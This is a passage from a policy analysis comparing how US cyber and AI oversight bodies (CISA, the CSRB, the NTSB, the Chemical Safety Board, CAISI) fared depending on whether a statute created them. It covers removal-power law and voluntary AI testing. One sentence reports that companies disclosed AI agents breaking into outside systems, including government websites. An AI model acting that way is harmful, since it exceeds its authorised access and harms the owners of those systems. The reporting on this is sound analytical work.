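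The statute did make it easier to rebuild CISA than to create a new agency. CISA could send out job offers in June 2026 under powers it already had, and its recruits joined existing divisions. Congress could also fund hiring at an agency that was already running. A new agency would first have needed a law, and even the uncontroversial 2018 Act took 16 months to pass.

But the slowest parts of the work have little to do with law. Recruits need clearances and then experience. According to the Cybersecurity Dive report, many of CISA's longtime partners in critical infrastructure no longer trust it for guidance or help. CISA depends on such partners because most of its help to companies is voluntary. Walkinshaw has warned that it will be hard to win back people whom officials publicly criticised and pushed out. A new agency would also have had to earn trust, but without that history to overcome.

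### A reporting law that waits for a rule

Other cyber laws have different weaknesses. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires operators to report a major cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. These duties begin only once CISA issues a final rule defining who must report and what counts as an incident, and more than four and a half years after the law passed, they have not begun.

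Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, a few weeks late, and then missed the final deadline of October 2025. It also missed its own target of May 2026. The lapse in DHS funding had pushed its planned meetings with industry from March and April to June, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA then missed a September target and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the review was still under way on 11 November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

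The cuts only partly explain the delay. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected that the definition of an incident was so broad that it would flood the agency with minor reports, and that the rule overlapped with other federal requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). A fully staffed agency would also have had to deal with those objections, though it might have done so faster.

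Missing a deadline had no automatic consequence. Someone could ask a court to order CISA to finish, but the companies that the rule would bind have little reason to sue. The delay also undercuts John Miller's argument that Congress should wait for the mandatory reports before deciding whether the review board needed subpoena power, because the reports still have not started nearly three years after he made it.

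### A law with an expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, known as CISA 2015, is a separate law that shares the agency's initials. It gives companies an antitrust exemption, protection from some lawsuits, and confidentiality when they share information about cyber threats with one another or with the government. Congress gave the law a ten-year sunset clause, so it expired on 30 September 2025 without a vote to repeal it.

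A government shutdown began the next day. On 12 November Congress revived the law in the bill that reopened the government, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). It then lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February Trump signed a spending act that extended it to 30 September and applied the extension retroactively, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). In September Congress extended it again, to 11 December 2026, in a stopgap funding bill.

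Few members of Congress oppose the cyber information-sharing law itself. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants free-speech protections added, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has passed a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reported that a Senate vote to begin debate on its version of the bill failed in July over unrelated disputes about Iran and the size of the defence budget.

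The first lapse seems to have done limited practical damage, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Six weeks may have been too short for companies to change their habits, and a longer gap could do more harm. Industry groups warned in July that it would also threaten Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse that companies and agencies use to find and repair software flaws, because Gold Eagle relies on the law's protections.

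The 2018 Act has no end date, but the authorization for one of CISA's main programmes does. Congress authorized the National Cybersecurity Protection System, the intrusion-detection programme that includes Einstein, under a separate law, the Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act. The September stopgap also extended that authorization to the same date in December, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026).

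## Whether legal form explains the different outcomes

CISA, created by statute, survived the change of administration in January 2025, while the CSRB, created by executive order, did not. Two cases cannot support a general rule that a body lasts if Congress codifies it, and these two also differed in size, in how many people relied on them and in whom they had embarrassed.

CISA had thousands of employees, while the board had part-time members and borrowed staff. Federal agencies use CISA's tools every day, and state officials know their CISA advisers, so people would notice within days if the agency closed. Nobody's daily work depended on the board's reports, so an administration could dismiss all its members and hear complaints mainly from former officials and members of Congress.

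If resentment had decided which body survived, CISA should have done worse, because it had contradicted Trump himself about the 2020 election, while the board's harshest criticism was of Microsoft. Resentment probably does help to explain which parts of CISA shrank, since election security was among the first to be cut. It explains little about the board, because the January 2025 memo covered every advisory committee in the Department of Homeland Security.

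### Sorting the bodies by legal basis and by function

One way to separate the effect of a statute from the effect of function is to sort comparable bodies by both.

| | Operating agency | Review or advisory panel |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own statute | CISA: still works, with about a third fewer staff | CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee: lost all its members in January 2025. National Transportation Safety Board: still investigates, though Trump fired two members. Chemical Safety Board: waited seven years for money, and Congress has since refused to close it |
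| Has no statute of its own | NPPD: lasted 11 years, until Congress turned it into CISA. CAISI: still works, under a new name since June 2025 | CSRB: lost all its members in January 2025, with no replacements by late November 2026 |

The history of NPPD, CISA's predecessor, is the first reason to doubt that legal form explains the different outcomes. NPPD survived the handovers from George W. Bush to Barack Obama and from Obama to Trump without a statute for the directorate as a whole, though a statute did require some of its parts. It kept growing because it had staff, a yearly appropriation and work that each administration wanted done. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, has also outlasted the president under whom it began, but its record is much shorter, and a secretary who lost interest in it could still close it by directive.

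The Cybersecurity Advisory Committee is a second problem for the idea that legal form explains the different outcomes. Unlike the CSRB, it had a basis in statute, but the same memo removed the members of both. The statute may have helped only two months later, when DHS chose which committees to terminate. A statute therefore seems to protect a panel from being abolished much better than it protects the members from being removed.

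A large operating agency with a statute can still fare far worse than CISA. A 1998 law recognised the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, as a separate agency. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 80 percent of its programmes, dismissed nearly all its staff and moved what remained into the State Department, although Congress had passed no law abolishing it. Far more people depended on USAID than on CISA, but most of them lived abroad and could not vote in American elections.

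The two statutory investigation boards in the table are the most useful cases for designing an incident review body because they do the kind of work the CSRB did, and Congress gave them what DHS wanted for the CSRB in 2023.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1966 as part of the Department of Transportation and separated it from the department in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident and the most serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Its work on plane crashes often requires it to criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and is still part of the department. The CSRB had the same difficulty with CISA but never gained similar independence.

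The NTSB has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. Under the 1974 act, the president may remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena documents and witnesses. Its investigators may enter an accident site, examine company records and take wreckage away for tests. Its investigations have priority over those of other federal agencies unless the attorney general concludes that someone may have caused the accident deliberately. The board cannot fine an airline or order a repair. It makes recommendations, and the transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department.

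Congress also barred litigants from using the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. A company that admits a mistake to investigators therefore need not fear that a jury will hear the board's conclusion about the cause. The protection does not cover the investigators' purely factual reports. It applies whether or not the company cooperated voluntarily, unlike the protection DHS proposed for the CSRB in 2023.

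In practice the NTSB seldom needs to force anyone to cooperate. It relies on a "party system", in which it invites the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and others whose staff or products were involved to help gather facts. The FAA always takes part. The companies supply engineers who know the equipment, and in return they learn early what went wrong and can fix it. They may not send lawyers or insurers, or release information without permission. They can submit proposed findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and the members vote on the probable cause.

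The party system raises the same conflict-of-interest objection that critics made to industry seats on the CSRB. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow and colleagues, 1999), a RAND study that the NTSB commissioned, warned that parties who expect to be sued have an interest in the outcome, and urged the NTSB to draw more on independent experts. The NTSB defends the system by saying that companies may supply evidence but get no vote, whereas an executive from one company could judge another on the CSRB.

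The NTSB can also exclude a party or embarrass it. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators on 6 March that Boeing had still not named the workers on the team responsible for such panels. Boeing supplied the names that day. In June the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information because an executive had discussed the case with reporters. The NTSB could have used its subpoena power at any point, but public pressure got Boeing to supply the names, much as it had got Microsoft to make a correction.

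On 5 May 2025 a White House official emailed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chair, that his position was terminated immediately, without giving a reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Brown was a Democrat appointed by Biden, and his term ran to 31 December 2026. Experts could not recall a similar firing at the NTSB, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). The White House later said it fired Brown because of his performance.

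In March 2026 the Trump administration fired a second member of the National Transportation Safety Board, Todd Inman, also without explanation. Inman was a Republican who had worked in Trump's first administration, and he had been the board's public face after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. By then the Senate had confirmed John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive and pilot, to Brown's seat, as Reuters' *Todd Inman* (2026) reported. The seat had been empty for more than nine months.

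The NTSB's investigations continued after the firings, more because of its permanent staff than its removal clause. The Associated Press reported that when Inman left, the NTSB's website showed three members out of five, and the board had nearly 1,250 open cases. Career investigators do most of the work on those cases, and the NTSB pays them from its own appropriation. The CSRB's members did much of the investigating themselves, so the Salt Typhoon review ended when they left.

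### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board is closer in size to the CSRB. Congress created it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, six years after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and a year after an explosion killed 23 workers at a Phillips plant in Texas. Congress modelled it on the NTSB and gave it the same five seats and five-year terms, and a similar removal clause. It can subpoena evidence and enter plants but cannot penalise anyone. Litigants may not use its conclusions in damages suits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Labor Department must respond to its recommendations within 180 days.

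For more than seven years, the Chemical Safety Board existed only in law. In 1995 the Clinton administration decided not to seek money for it and left chemical accidents to the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the two agencies that regulate the plants. Congress eventually appropriated $4 million for fiscal 1998, and the board opened in January 1998. The CSRB first met nine months after Biden signed the order creating it.

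One of the Chemical Safety Board's statutory duties also went unfulfilled long after the board opened. The 1990 law required it to write a rule making companies report accidental chemical releases. It had not done so by 2019, when a federal judge, ruling in a suit by environmental groups, gave it a year. The board issued the rule in 2020, thirty years after the law. CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents is also overdue.

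The board was also short of members. From May 2020 until February 2022, its chair, Katherine Lemos, was the only one. A backlog of unfinished investigations built up, and her successors were still clearing it in 2023. Congress had provided for five members, but the law could not make a president nominate them promptly.

Trump proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board in every budget of his first term, and Congress funded it each time. For fiscal 2026 he again proposed closing it, this time by the end of September 2026. The administration argued that the board duplicated the work of the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Both agencies investigate accidents, but they mainly look for violations of their own rules, while a separate board can conclude that the rules were inadequate. Congress rejected the plan, and the spending act Trump signed in January 2026 gave the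 board about $14 million, roughly its previous level.

This is better evidence for codification than anything in CISA's history. The Chemical Safety Board is small, few people depend on it from day to day, and it criticises companies by name. A president who wanted to close it repeatedly failed, because closing it required Congress to vote for it and the board had its own line in a spending bill. DHS could remove all the CSRB's members with a one-page document. The evidence is not conclusive, because unions and parts of the chemical industry also defended the Chemical Safety Board, and Congress might have defended a popular board created by executive order too.

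### What studies of agency survival measured

Political scientists have tried to settle the question with many more cases. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Herbert Kaufman (1976) found that in a sample of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, 148 (85 percent) still existed in 1973. His method misses any organisation that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, so it makes government bodies look more durable than they are.

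David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following agencies from their creation. He used the official government manual to list more than 400 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 62 percent had ended. He then used hazard models to estimate the chance that an agency would end in a given year if it had lasted until then. The risk rose when political opponents of an agency's creators came to power. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), he also found that agencies with more insulation from the president, such as those outside the departments or under members with fixed terms, tended to last longer.

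*Agencies by Presidential Design* (William Howell and Lewis, 2002), often cited alongside this work, examines how agencies are built, not how long they last. Among 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995, those set up by presidents or department heads were significantly less insulated from presidential control than those set up by Congress. Together, the studies suggest that statutes lead to insulation and that insulation leads to longer lives. This is an argument for a statute, but the studies don't show how many years a statute adds.

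The comparison also has a selection problem, because Congress tends to legislate for bodies that already have strong support, and that support would help them survive under any legal form. Howell and Lewis found that presidents created more agencies on their own when Congress found it harder to pass laws. As a result, bodies created by executive order include many that lacked a majority in Congress. CISA and the CSRB fit this pattern, since the CISA Act had broad support and the bill for the board did not. Comparing survival rates would therefore overstate how much a statute helps a body survive.

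Later work mostly confirms that politics matters, but it complicates the role of law. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, tracked every federal domestic programme that began between 1971 and 2003. Programmes fared worse when the party balance in Congress had shifted from what it was when they were enacted. All of these programmes were based in law, so legal form cannot explain the differences between them.

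*The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2016) studied British executive agencies, which ministers usually set up inside departments without an act of Parliament. Ministers tended to end agencies their predecessors had created, and missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of being ended. That resembles what happened to the CSRB, whose first three reports seem to have played no part in DHS's decision. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) found that the design of New Deal organisations affected their survival, but that this effect changed as the organisations aged.

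The Lewis data leave out advisory commissions, so the statistics apply more to bodies like CISA than to panels like the CSRB. These studies also mainly record whether a body ended. They would not capture the loss of a third of CISA's staff, and a measure based on legal existence would count the CSRB as still existing today. The evidence suggests that a statute makes a body harder to abolish, though nobody has cleanly measured by how much, and does much less to keep it staffed.

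### Fixed terms and party balance after Trump v. Slaughter

Designers who wanted to protect a body's members from dismissal, as well as protect the body itself, used to copy the NTSB's removal clause. They relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court let Congress restrict the removal of members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities. Slaughter sued, as did dismissed members of other bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* counts at least eight independent agencies whose members went to court.

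On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three, holding in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's removal clause violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, that officers who exercise it do so on his behalf, and that he can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the majority considered all of these executive functions. The Court had upheld the clause in 1935 because it considered the commission to have no executive power, and the majority overruled whatever remained of that decision.

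Slaughter argued that courts should accept removal limits that Congress had reasonably chosen. The majority replied that on this principle Congress could take most of the Justice Department away from the president. The dissenters, led by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, pointed to the dozens of agencies with such limits and argued that long practice deserves weight. Roberts answered that Congress had also written nearly 300 legislative vetoes into law, and the Court still struck them down in 1983.

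The NTSB was an early test of how far the ruling reaches. Brown's lawyers argued in Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) that the NTSB's work is mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and that its members hold no substantial executive power. Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed the case on 31 October 2026. She accepted that Trump had broken the terms of the 1974 act but held that the act could not bind him, according to the conservative site RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026). She counted investigating accidents, coordinating disaster responses, assisting law enforcement and issuing binding regulations as executive functions. She also found that Brown had not shown enough for his racial discrimination claim to proceed. An appeal could hardly return him to his seat before his term ends on 31 December.

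Friedrich's list matters for any future review board. The Supreme Court declined to define the limits of executive power and cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, which suggested that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" might count as an aid to Congress. A board that only investigated and reported might fit that description. But the NTSB mostly investigates and reports, and Friedrich still found that its members wield executive power. Her decision does not bind other courts, and she relied on several functions that a narrower board could do without. A designer could leave out rule-making and law enforcement in the hope of keeping a removal clause, but it would be unwise to rely on that working.

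A fixed term is still lawful. Roberts read James Madison as accepting a limited term for an officer whom the president could remove before it ended. Such a term now sets the latest date at which a member must leave or seek reappointment, but no longer guarantees service until then. It can still deter a president from firing a member early, but only if the president wants the seat filled and would have to wait for the Senate to confirm a successor, as with Brown's seat.

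Rules on party balance have the same gap. Congress can limit how many members come from one party, but that does not oblige the president to fill the other seats. According to a 2018 count reported by The Washington Times (2025), 23 federal agencies had balance rules, and only 11 of them also had removal clauses. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the newspaper that the administration was attacking the limits on firing and not the balance rules. It had little need to attack the balance rules, because a president can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty without breaking those rules. The newspaper also reported that Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said "No" when a reporter asked whether he would appoint Democrats to such commissions.

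Some agencies have owed their independence to convention rather than law. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that no statute formally protects members of the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Federal Election Commission from removal, and that this had generally not prevented the agencies from being independent. He also warned that presidents can reclassify career posts as policy-making ones, which removes much of the holders' protection against dismissal. At a body like the NTSB, where investigators carry the work from one set of members to the next, reclassification could do more damage than losing a member.

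Congress could protect a review board from the president's removal power by putting it in the legislative branch. The head of GAO, Congress's auditing agency, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. GAO can also subpoena some records. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive work to an officer it can remove. A board in the legislative branch could therefore investigate and publish but not enforce anything, and it would probably find it harder to obtain the intelligence that the CSRB received as part of DHS.

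## 2023 to 2026: a federal AI testing centre without a statute of its own

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety, in Britain. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI. The institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and standards. Its staff were to develop ways to test advanced AI models and run some of the tests themselves, but they could not require companies to provide models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Its staff and their British counterparts later tested models from both companies together.

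A House committee approved a bill on 11 September 2024 that would have written the institute into law, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all endorsed it, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The full House never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so the institute still had no statute when Trump took office on 20 January.

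### Why the institute outlived the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the basis for the AI Safety and Security Board at DHS and ended a requirement that developers of the most powerful models report safety-test results to the government. NIST lost only its assignments under the order, which were to write guidelines and benchmarks for testing AI. The order had not mentioned the AI Safety Institute.

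The institute used powers that NIST already had. Under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, NIST develops standards and guidelines for AI, may support research on how to measure it, and may sign cooperative research agreements with companies. Raimondo only had to organise this work in a new unit, much as the health secretary had created an office by directive in 1977. Her successor, Howard Lutnick, could have closed the unit just as easily. NIST's powers therefore explain why the revocation did not close the institute, but not why Lutnick kept it.

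On 3 June 2025, Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He wanted CAISI to be the main government contact for companies that want their models tested. Its staff would look for national security risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and examine foreign models for weaknesses and hidden back doors. They would also oppose foreign rules that burden American companies.

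The staff could already do much of this work. In September 2025 CAISI published an assessment that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance and security. The administration disliked regulation, but it had little reason to object to a centre whose tests were voluntary and whose findings could help American companies compete with a Chinese rival.

Unlike the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, the institute's staff were NIST employees, so a memo cancelling memberships could not have ended their work overnight. Congress also kept funding the work, giving CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

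### What survival looked like in 2026

CAISI kept testing models in 2026, but its leadership and public role weakened. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. The administration's hostility to Anthropic was reportedly part of the reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall took over but resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

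Outsiders could also see less of what the centre did. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that testing and research continued.

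CAISI had little say when the administration intervened over three powerful models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI is part of Commerce, and its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's technology days before it went offline. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access.

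Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. The companies' safety documents for these models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since CAISI may have reported findings that the companies did not publish.

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's if one counts only the $10 million CAISI gets from Congress, as the Associated Press does, or almost six times by Transformer's count of CAISI's funding, which includes a share of a government loan.

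In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

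Two former officials told the Associated Press that, by November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because staff who work closer to the president may have more influence on decisions but less freedom to disagree with them in public.

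### The bill to codify the centre

On 18 June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, a bill to write the centre into law. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), lists Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, among its co-sponsors. The bill's stated purpose is American leadership in the "research, development, and evaluation" of AI systems. The 2024 bill referred to evaluating their "robustness, resilience, and safety". The new description omits those words, and "safety" has also been removed from the centre's name.

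The House Science Committee's substitute text (2026) would add a section on the centre to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and require that it be established within 60 days of enactment. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials. Companies could volunteer their most advanced models for confidential evaluation, and the bill would protect the information they shared from public disclosure and from use by regulators, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Security and Innovation Act*. The centre would also help write voluntary standards and track risks from foreign AI. It could not regulate companies, according to the bill tracker Modern Action.

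The bill would order a study of whether the centre should move out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to a standalone agency within the department, and whether it needs more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with strict safety testing.

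Funding is the least settled part of the bill. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called this "insufficient" at the committee's 25 June meeting. He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Transformer also gives a procedural reason, which is that a House rule barred the bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling.

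Nobody at the committee argued that $20 million was enough. Babin supported a higher figure, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have backed the amendment. In July Obernolte told Kratsios at a hearing that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that CAISI needed more resources, partly because private companies pay its potential recruits far more. Whatever Congress authorizes, CAISI would still depend on the yearly appropriation, which has not exceeded $10 million.

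The committee approved the bill 29 to 0. Like the CISA Act of 2018, it would write existing work into law without adding powers over companies.

H.R. 9363 would have prevented few of the setbacks of 2026. A secretary could no longer close the centre by directive, and staff might find it easier to commit to a permanent body. But a president could probably still dismiss its director, since even a clause protecting the post would be legally vulnerable after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The confidentiality terms might persuade more companies to volunteer their models, but they would not restore the published assessments. The bill would also leave CAISI's advice as easy to ignore as it was in the decisions on Mythos and Fable.

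The House had not voted on the bill by mid-September. It is one of 11 pieces of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. They split the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces for a floor vote in December.

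The full draft would go further than H.R. 9363. It would authorize $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it license the independent organisations that audit AI developers. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. Most Democrats rejected this override as too broad, so CAISI's best chance of more money is in the same package as the most disputed provision.

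In late November House Republicans still hoped to pass the wider bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If they fail, H.R. 9363 will lapse and its supporters will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority. The annual defence bill is another possible route. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push from both parties to attach limits on AI chip exports to that bill. It is unclear whether anyone has secured a place in it for CAISI.

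### Testing and self-policing without Congress

While the codification bill waited, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the NSA and CISA to design a classified process for testing how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then invites the developer to give it access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer also helps choose these partners, who get early access so that they can use the model to secure critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

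All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licence or government approval before release. The classified process may be necessary, because a public test of hacking ability could help hackers, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. CAISI takes part in the administration's testing arrangements, though the order put the NSA and a short-staffed CISA in charge of the benchmarks.

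A later president could revoke the June order and end the process, but the two agencies would remain and keep whatever expertise they had gained, as NIST did after Trump revoked Biden's order.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies disclosed new cases that month of AI agents breaking into outside systems, including government websites, and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The administration responded to the wave of alarm about AI on 29 September, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI.

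The accord is a one-page pledge. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models during training and use, an internal team to check that those controls work, and an outside auditor. An independent committee of each company's board would review compliance. The controls are meant to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and to stop models from hacking into other systems, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

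At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to hold the first board reviews by the same date (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, but the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, and no law penalises a company that misses a deadline.

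Trump also signed two executive orders on 29 September, neither of which set up any testing. One revamped a government services website. The other directed the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents other than statutes. NIST's main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term by the following day. By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in three years. Renaming CISA would be harder, because Congress wrote its name into the 2018 Act.

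On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI and keep the United States in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs it with three vice chairs: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The Force answers directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

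All four leaders hold senior government posts, so the Force could begin work without new appointments. This arrangement also makes the Force entirely dependent on the president, who can remove its leaders or stop convening it. If the Force acquires its own staff and expenses, it may eventually need Congress to fund it, because a rule limits spending on agencies more than a year old.

### Reviews that companies could not refuse

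An executive order can invite companies to submit their models, but requiring all of them to do so as a condition of release would almost certainly take a statute. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill with such a requirement, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. Commerce would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access to them before a first release or after a substantial change, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

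The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk reported that a developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could also release it if the government missed its deadline.

The deadline protects companies from an agency that never decides, but it makes the system depend on the NSA having enough reviewers. A hostile administration could undermine the law without repealing it, by understaffing the reviews and letting the deadline pass. The regulations could also take years, as CISA's overdue incident-reporting rule has. The bill was introduced less than eight weeks before it would lapse.

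| Body or process | Rests on | Must companies take part? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI today | NIST's existing powers | No | The commerce secretary |
| NSA and CISA benchmarking | Executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | The president |
| White House accord | A signed pledge | No | Any company can withdraw |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president's direction | No | The president |
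| CAISI under H.R. 9363, if enacted | Statute | No | Congress |
| Reviews under the American AI Security Act, if enacted | Statute | Yes | Congress |

### The arguments for an order and for a statute

Supporters of the administration's approach argue that Congress could do serious damage by legislating. Emil Michael said in November that the government wanted a framework that would give Americans confidence in the companies, and warned that the alternative was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry" (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). When the companies signed the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

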